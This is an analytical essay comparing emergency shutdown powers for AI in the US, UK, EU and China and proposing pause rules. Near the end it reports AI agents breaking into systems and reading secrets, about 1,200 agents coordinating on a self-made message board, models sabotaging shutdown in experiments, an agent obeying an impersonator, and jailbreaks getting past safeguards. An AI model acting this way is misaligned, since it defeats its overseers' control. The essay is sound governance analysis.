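Marlin also warns that attackers could steal the switch, hold it for ransom or forge an order. Part of this risk exists without the bill, because the companies can already turn their models off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The bill adds the risk of forged orders, because a company facing fines of $20 million a day will want to obey quickly, and the bill doesn't say how it should check that an order is genuine.

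Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN that a kill switch won't hold up in the long run (The News International, *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI*, 2026). If he is right, an off switch is still useful while it works, but people shouldn't accept more dangerous models because they have one. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when. Lieu and Moran's bill specifies who would use it, but what it would turn off and when depend on how officials read "may include" and "structured testing".

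### Where the bills stand in Congress

The House bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of a new Congress in January. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, so he will have more influence over the House's agenda next year if the bill fails now.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has a separate proposal, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls the AI Emergency Button Act. In mid-September he asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul said Congress needed more facts first, and asked whether every search engine or tool for prescribing drugs would need a shutdown switch.

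Lieu's bill only partly addresses Paul's objection. The $100 million threshold excludes most software, but the bill also covers companies that run systems containing a covered model, so it could apply to a large search engine. In any case, the Senate requires unanimous consent for the fast procedure Kennedy was trying to use to create an emergency power, and that requirement exists so that senators can stop hasty bills.

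Senators have also discussed a "duty of care" bill that would require developers to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities ask a court for an injunction against a dangerous model. The official who wanted the shutdown would have to persuade a judge, who would examine the evidence before the model went offline. This would take longer than an order from the secretary, but judges can hear urgent requests in days.

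### Britain chose inspection over a kill switch

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. The government would have to give notice where possible, and those affected could challenge the decision in the High Court. Members of the House of Lords called for similar powers in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

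The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use it, or develop another like it, elsewhere.

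This is a good argument about foreign hackers, who don't need British computers. It is weaker for a harmful system running in a British data centre, because the authorities could cut off the data centre's network connection or power supply. Blocking a foreign model could also protect British organisations that had given it control over something important, although they would need another way to do the work.

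On 19 October the government proposed an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, calls it a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it passes, British officials may find out about a dangerous model sooner, though they would still depend on the company or a foreign government to stop it.

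### The European Union can restrict a model or let one skip its checks

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

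The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act sets no timetable for the dialogue and no end date for a restriction. This procedure suits a danger that develops over months, but if one developed over hours, the Commission would have to rely on the company to cooperate before it could impose a fine.

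The same law normally requires companies to assess a high-risk AI system, such as certain tools for the police, before anyone may use it. In an emergency, Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system into use before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key infrastructure. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system and ask for permission during or after its use.

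This power lets an authority permit a system, so its limits matter more than those of a power that can only stop one. The permission lasts for a limited period while the normal assessment continues. The authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception shortens the procedure but keeps the same standard. The Commission and the other member states have 15 days to object, and the authority must withdraw the permission if it is unjustified.

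Police who have already begun must stop immediately and discard all the results if the authority refuses permission. This removes much of the benefit of asking late. But discarding a result doesn't undo an arrest already made because of it, so the rule works best when someone checks within hours.

### China has plans for AI emergencies and can suspend services

China added AI security to its national emergency response plan in February 2025, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan divides emergency preparation and response among national and local authorities. In the first hours of an emergency, this division may matter more than a new legal power, because officials who have never worked together lose time finding out who is responsible. The plan does not include a procedure for shutting down a particular model.

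In China, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a public AI service if the company commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. Regulators can also have access blocked to foreign services that break the rules. But the same rules ban content that undermines state power, so the authorities can use a suspension for political censorship as easily as for safety. People outside the government would find it hard to tell which was the reason for a sudden shutdown.

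### A month of government access before release

President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could offer two days or none, and the order does not really impose a waiting period. It also gives the testers no authority to cancel a release. However, companies know that if they refuse, Commerce can send an export control letter.

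Early access is still useful if the testers find faults that the company can fix before the public has the model. A month may be too short to find them all, since thousands of users try more tricks than a small team can. Government testers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers got past them. But a longer window would delay a better tool for people who defend computer systems, and a rival that doesn't take part could release first.

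A review before release also comes too late for dangers inside the company. No rule about releases would have applied to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Two or three months before a model helps build the next one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after building a much stronger model before using it internally to help develop its successor. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

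The reason to wait at that point is that a model that writes the code and designs the tests for the next model could pass on a hidden fault or make it harder to detect, and people would become less able to check the work with each generation. Testers could use the 60 to 90 days to look for such faults while the stronger model's influence was still limited, and the government could act on their findings by blocking training.

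David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. But the wait would probably put the leader at a disadvantage, because it would hold back whichever company had just built a much stronger model while the others caught up.

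The harder objections are practical. Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger", and a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of one large one. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. Internal use is also hard to observe from outside. When an engineer asks the new model for advice on training the next one, the company's own records are almost the only evidence, so the rule would depend heavily on evaluators' access to them.

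How much a wait slows a company depends on how often it makes such a jump. If one came every 12 months, a 90-day wait would cover about a quarter of the time between jumps, and it would slow the company less if work could continue with the older model. If AI speeds up research and the jumps come every four months, the wait would cover about three quarters of that time. Foreign companies outside the law would not have to wait. A fixed number of days would therefore need regular revision. Those revisions should also go through the slow procedure, because companies will press hardest to shorten the wait when the race is closest.

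### How soon companies must report incidents

The table lists the main deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the AI Kill Switch Act is only a bill.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or, for the shorter deadline, the risk |
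| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | The company becomes aware of the incident |

It makes sense for the EU to vary its reporting deadlines by incident, because a failing power grid needs a response before anyone has finished an investigation. A flat 15-day deadline gives companies time to write a careful report but is far too long for a warning. California's 24-hour rule solves this problem only when the company already recognises that somebody is in imminent danger.

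All these deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident. On 24 July, Anthropic identified three break-ins by its models, the earliest from April. If the rules in the table had applied, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 27 July and a 15-day deadline on 8 August. That 12-day difference is small compared with the months the earliest break-in went unnoticed. A duty to search test records every week would have brought the first report forward by much more than a shorter deadline would.

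A company that would rather not know about incidents also benefits from detecting them late, because the less it monitors, the fewer it has to report. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum standard for monitoring. Moran introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

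Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state deadlines. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would instead let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast found that no bill text had followed. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules.

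### Triggers, deciders, duration and review

The table compares the American and EU powers with the two waits.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No end date | The same secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (law) | The Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No end date | EU courts |
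| EU AI Act, Article 46 (law) | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | National authority; in urgent cases police can start first | A limited period, during the normal assessment | The Commission and other member states, within 15 days |
| Access before release (executive order) | A company plans to release a highly capable model | The company, which may decline | Up to 30 days | No veto for the testers |
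| Amodei's wait (proposal) | A company has built a much stronger model | Congress, by passing a law | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Outside testers; the government could block risky training |

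## Which checks keep an emergency channel from being abused?

The AI Kill Switch Act sets a trigger for emergency orders and provides a route to court, but it sets no end date for them, so an order could outlast the danger. An emergency channel needs several checks because each one blocks only some kinds of abuse, but each also makes a real emergency harder to handle.

| Check | Abuse it blocks | How someone could evade it | Cost in a real emergency |
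|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-only power | Changing rules or taking money under cover of a crisis | Stopping a safeguard | Nobody can install a repair |
| Narrow trigger | Treating an ordinary dispute as an emergency | Stretching the definition, or provoking the event | An unforeseen danger may not qualify |
| Separating who declares from who acts | Granting oneself power | Putting an ally in the other post | Time spent reaching a second person |
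| Expiry and single use | Keeping a measure or a power after the danger has passed | Declaring the emergency again | Protection may lapse too soon |
| Rising threshold | Prolonging an emergency with a bare majority | Passing the same powers as an ordinary rule | A minority can end a measure that people still need |
| Public record | Secret or misdescribed use | Deciding that an event needn't go in the record | Attackers learn what defenders know |
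| After-the-fact review | Acting in bad faith without consequences | Ending the measure before anyone rules on it | Fear of blame makes people hesitate |
| Ban on changing the channel's rules | Removing the other checks | Changing the rules just before declaring | A faulty rule stays in place |

### What the power can do, and when

An emergency power that can only stop activity limits the damage a thief can do with stolen keys, but a stop can still trap users. To prevent this, the cryptocurrency exchange Curve restricts what its emergency committee can stop. According to Elem and Talmon, the committee can halt the issue of new tokens, for example, but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals, so users can always leave.

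Stopping something can also weaken oversight. An engineer who pauses a monitoring tool has technically only stopped something, but has also removed a safeguard. An AI company should therefore list what its emergency power may stop, and leave safeguards off the list.

The trigger for an emergency power has to exclude ordinary disputes but still cover unfamiliar dangers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a Korean law that lets government agencies require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Officials could hardly use that wording against a company for criticising them. But they probably couldn't have used it against the break-in at Hugging Face either, because the agents that broke in were after data.

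If the trigger is vague, people may lose time in an emergency arguing about whether it has begun. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn that disagreement over thresholds can block coordinated action, and they want governments to settle well in advance who will act and with what authority. Elem and Talmon recommended that Gnosis Chain publish its criteria before the next incident and score each incident against them, on factors such as the type of attack and the share of the network's money affected. Published scores make a false emergency easier to spot, but an attacker could also learn from them how to stay just below the threshold.

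### Who uses it, and for how long

According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would divide the decision to block a model among three parties. A private verifier would find the model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general would ask for a block, and a court would decide. The president chooses the federal attorney general but not the state ones, so no single politician could easily control every step. This process would work for a release planned for next month, but it is too slow for an attack under way.

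California's oil refineries separate the role of recommending a shutdown from that of ordering one, without adding much delay. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard and let the operator in charge of the unit order one, Perez explains. An AI company could give its engineers the first role and its duty officer the second.

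Either a particular stop or the power to order stops can expire. A stop should expire quickly. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons and lapse after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. The order would also have to set the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that the company has met them. The power to order stops should usually last until a replacement is ready, because attackers may strike after the power lapses, as they did with Balancer's older pools.

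A single-use limit has a similar weakness, because an attacker can provoke the committee into using up its power on a small decoy. Requiring more signatures for a second use would be safer than forbidding it.

Rising thresholds, such as Ackerman's increasing majorities, work only if the voters are independent. If a chief executive appoints all five members of a committee, requiring four votes instead of three adds little protection. A high threshold can also give one person a veto. Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate in a DAO holds a median of 42% of delegated votes. A delegate with that share could block any extension needing 60%, even if all the other delegates supported it.

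### Records, review and the channel's own rules

Companies can keep an event out of a public record by deciding that it doesn't count. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the European AI Office about the later break-in at an Australian government portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. An emergency channel can have a simpler rule that every use goes in the record, whatever the incident. An outside reviewer can see sensitive details immediately, and the public can see them later.

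Reviewing emergency stops afterwards is the best main check where a mistaken stop does little harm. Under London's railway rules, people may stop an escalator in an emergency, but anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause faces a fine. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority instead tried to prevent pranks by not publicising its escalator stop buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

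Even a marked emergency button may go unused. In February 2026, riders near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then campaigned for people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked. A company that blames its on-call staff for every mistaken pause should expect some of them to hesitate to pause, too.

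The ban on changing the channel's rules protects all the other checks, and it has to cover software as well as documents. According to Perez, investigators in 2017 found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers designed to shut the plant down safely. They found the malware only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

A complete ban can hinder the response to an attack, though. During the attack on Radiant Capital in October 2024, the attacker controlled some of the keyholders' devices. According to Elem and Talmon's timeline, Radiant removed those keyholders from its multisig about six and a half hours after the theft began. A reasonable exception would let people remove a compromised keyholder but not lower the number of signatures required. Going from 9 of 12 to 9 of 11 makes the power slightly harder to use, so a thief could benefit only by removing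 so many keyholders that too few remain to act.

### Why stopping should be fast and loosening slow

The default of fast stops and slow rule changes also appears in plans for AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a single project to build very advanced AI. Under these rules, either technical staff or the leadership could start an emergency pause, but before entering its next stage the project would need a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that going ahead is safe.

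A pause is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real, multiplied by the harm the pause would prevent, exceeds the harm the pause would cause. If pausing a research test would cause 1 unit of harm and could prevent 100, staff should pause whenever they think the chance of real danger is above 1%. They can reach that level of suspicion within minutes, and a long investigation would only give the harm time to happen.

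Waiting to loosen a safeguard usually does less damage than loosening it wrongly. The company loses some revenue while it waits, but a bad change can expose people to irreversible harm.

The conclusion depends on how much harm a pause does. If hospitals rely on the model and pausing it does 20 units of harm, staff should pause only when the chance of real danger is above 20%, and they may need an hour to find out whether it is. Stopping should therefore be fastest where a stop does little harm and is easy to reverse, as in most internal tests.

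### When a stop does harm

The June 2026 order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety, and that the government had used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Anthropic couldn't limit the shutdown to fewer users because it had no quick way to sort them by nationality. Companies have to build the tools for a narrower shutdown before an emergency occurs.

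Operators can also narrow a broad stop as they learn more. In December 2025, the operators of the Flow blockchain halted the whole network after somebody created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. They then restricted only the 1,060 accounts involved, under 0.01% of the total, Elem and Talmon report. An AI company could adopt a similar rule, under which a pause of a few hours may cover everyone, but for a longer one the company must specify which users, features or behavior it covers.

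Shutting down a model abruptly can also disrupt the services that depend on it. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where suddenly cutting the power can cause the leak or runaway reaction that operators want to prevent, so they follow a set sequence. Likewise, an AI agent that orders a hospital's medicines could stop accepting new tasks, finish or cancel the orders in progress, and hand the rest to staff. Somebody can still give the shutdown command within minutes, though carrying it out takes longer. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments.

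A company's rival might profit from repeated pauses. Suppose the rival reports a new jailbreak each time the company launches a model, and each report triggers a 24-hour pause. Ten reports would lose the company ten days of sales while customers are choosing a supplier. Requiring reproducible evidence would stop invented reports but not real reports of trivial flaws. A better rule would allow a pause only if the jailbreak gives people dangerous help that they can't easily get elsewhere. Testers could check this by trying the same jailbreak on other models, including the rival's.

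Making staff wait to loosen a safeguard does harm when the safeguard is faulty. If a new classifier wrongly refuses doctors' questions about overdoses, a 30-day wait leaves the fault in place for a month. Staff should be able to return immediately to the last version that passed the ordinary procedure, because people have already examined it. Any version looser than that should still go through the waiting period.

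### A design with three levels

The following rules are an illustration, and no company uses them.

- A duty officer may pause a model for up to 24 hours, whether the public is using it or staff are testing it.
- A committee may extend the pause to seven days, counted from its start.
- An outside body must approve anything longer.
- Loosening a safeguard always waits 30 days.

If nobody approves an extension in time, the pause ends. Ending a pause leaves the safeguards as they were, so it doesn't count as loosening them.

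### A real incident

In the Hugging Face break-in, these rules would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. If a duty officer had stopped every copy of the models within half an hour of the alert on 19 July, the agents could not have read the company's stored secrets later that day. The committee would have had a day to decide whether to extend the stop, until 26 July at the latest.

OpenAI found one more running version on 29 July. Without the outside body's approval, the pause would have ended three days before anyone discovered that the shutdown was incomplete.

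Hugging Face needed a pause after the earlier alert, on 27 June. The duty officer and the committee could have stopped the test only until 4 July, a week before the break-in began. The outside body would have had to extend the pause by at least a week, based on one alert and an agent's unauthorised internet use in May. It would not have had the clearest sign of how serious the problem was, because a successful pause would have prevented the agents from taking over an internal service in early July. The design would have worked only if investigators had used the first week to find out how the agents were reaching the internet.

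It would also have needed an outside body able to judge such evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that tests for loss of control and a system of certified assessors don't exist yet and will take years to build.

### A false alarm

Suppose a duty officer pauses a public chatbot at 2 a.m., and engineers find at 8 a.m. that the monitoring tool was faulty. Two such mistakes a year would take the chatbot offline for 12 hours, or 0.14% of the year. Most users could tolerate that, though a hospital using it would need a backup.

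The design fails here if nobody wants to restart the model. Whoever restarts it too early will be blamed for whatever happens next, but waiting a few more hours will probably draw no blame. If both pauses ran for the full 24 hours, the time offline would rise to 48 hours, or 0.55% of the year. The expiry limits the loss unless the committee extends the pause out of the same caution.

### A malicious insider

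A duty officer who wanted to hurt the company could pause the model for 24 hours, let the pause end and start another. The four rules don't prevent this, so they need a fifth that requires the committee's consent for a second pause within a week. But the company would then respond more slowly to a real attack that came within a week of a false alarm.

An insider could also pause a model that the company uses to monitor other models. This would look like a stop but leave the others unwatched. The company would have to pause those models too, or have a second monitor ready.

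The 30-day wait gives colleagues time to notice an insider who openly proposes to weaken a safeguard. A careful insider would avoid the procedure and edit the system prompt directly, as somebody did at xAI, or copy the weights. The design prevents neither, so the company would need separate access controls for its prompts and weights.

### A government acting in bad faith

A minister who wants to punish a company for criticising the government could cite a jailbreak as the reason. If a law had applied these limits to the order of 12 June, Commerce would have needed the outside body's approval to keep the controls in place from 19 June, 11 days before it lifted them. A company's own policy could not have imposed that limit on the government. Even a law would fail if officials could use another power instead, such as export controls.

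The minister could also fill the outside body with allies. South Korea's parliament ended martial law within hours because the president's opponents held a majority. An outside body should therefore have some members whom the government can neither appoint nor dismiss. The minister would still have seven days, and the threat of losing a week's business may be enough to make a company give in.

Officials acting in bad faith could also let a favoured company continue. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, warns that politicised decisions may even allow more dangerous models onto the market. Under the design, the minister's allies could let a dangerous model restart by failing to approve an extension. If the pause instead continued by default, they could punish a critic by failing to act. Requiring the body to vote and publish its reasons would at least make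 either abuse visible, but the design would still need a default for when the body misses the deadline.

### What can change during 30 days

A long wait can also make an approval out of date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a "stale approval", which was correct when a person was asked for it but is wrong by the time the action takes place, for example because other actions have since used up the budget. Approvals to change safety rules can go stale in the same way. Two teams may each get approval to loosen a different safeguard because the other safeguard would still catch mistakes. After 30 days, both changes take effect and neither safeguard is left. The company should check each change again on the last day, against everything else that has changed.

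The word "always" is also a problem, because defenders may need a model with fewer restrictions on the same day as a large cyberattack. The company could approve a list of trusted organisations in advance, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, so that giving one of them access would follow an existing rule instead of loosening one.

### A company policy doesn't enforce itself

Unlike a timelock, the 30-day rule is only a promise, and the company would control any software that enforced it. The rule would be closer to a timelock if an outside organisation held one of the keys needed to override that software.

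Expiry is also harder to enforce for AI models. A smart contract can be written to resume when its pause runs out, but an AI model may stay off until staff restart it. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found that none specifies when a stopped system may resume.

Nor does a single pause button stop an AI agent. Perez lists six places where people can interrupt one:

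- the model,
- its connections to tools and other services,
- the server that runs the agent's program,
- the servers that run the model,
- the computer chips, and
- the power supply.

Different companies may control an AI model and the programs that carry out its instructions. If one company stops the model, another company's program may still carry out instructions the model has already sent. A duty officer's authority is of little use if it covers only the model or only the programs.

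Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm from the AI Incident Database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked a technical way to do it, while for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, usually nobody had clear legal authority to intervene. Such databases miss many incidents, including some that people stopped early, so the true share may be lower. But for many AI systems, the lack of an emergency channel seems to be a bigger problem now than the abuse of one.

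### Nobody can recall copied weights

Arbitrum's council could take back stolen ether because the thief had left it on the network. Nobody can take back a model's weights this way once someone has copied them to a private computer. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* objects that a kill switch depends on a central point of control, which AI doesn't have once copies spread.

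Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI worldwide before deciding whether to use them. Those means would include controls on specialised chips. But they list a suitable emergency response plan among the open research questions.

Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their licence. Without a licence, these chips would not run copied weights, though older chips still would. An emergency stop usually lapses if nobody renews it, but here the AI system's permission to run would lapse instead. Whoever renewed the licences could shut down a critic by doing nothing, and the critic would have no order to challenge in court. A law could require the regulator to give reasons for each refusal and let a judge renew the licence while the refusal is being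 challenged.

A stop order may also be only a small part of the response to an escaped model. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a model or acting jointly with other countries, against a range of crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking just one could make the whole response fail. The researchers supplied the ratings themselves in a small pilot, and they don't hold the results strongly.

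### AI can act faster than people can decide

Perez notes that during the July break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up themselves. A duty officer who needs half an hour to decide can't keep up with every step such a group takes.

A model may also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. These tests were artificial, and in a separate study with more realistic scenarios the rate was about 16%. Even so, a stop shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. A model can act only through the program that carries out its instructions, and people can revoke that program's passwords and cut its connections whatever the model writes.

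Some agents obey too readily. One obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name, shutting itself down, deleting its files and giving the stranger its administrative rights. A stop command therefore needs proof of who sent it, and something other than the agent should check that proof.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that when people have little time to intervene, they may have to restrict what a system can do and make its actions reversible beforehand. Perez suggests putting a waiting period on the agent's own actions. A bank could delay an agent's transfer, and a company could delay a message or keep deleted files recoverable. The duty officer would then have time to cancel the action even if the agent had decided on it in a fraction of a second.

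Perez would limit these delays to actions that could do serious harm, and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous. An agent that detects a gas leak should be able to close the valve immediately, but reopening it could wait for a person.
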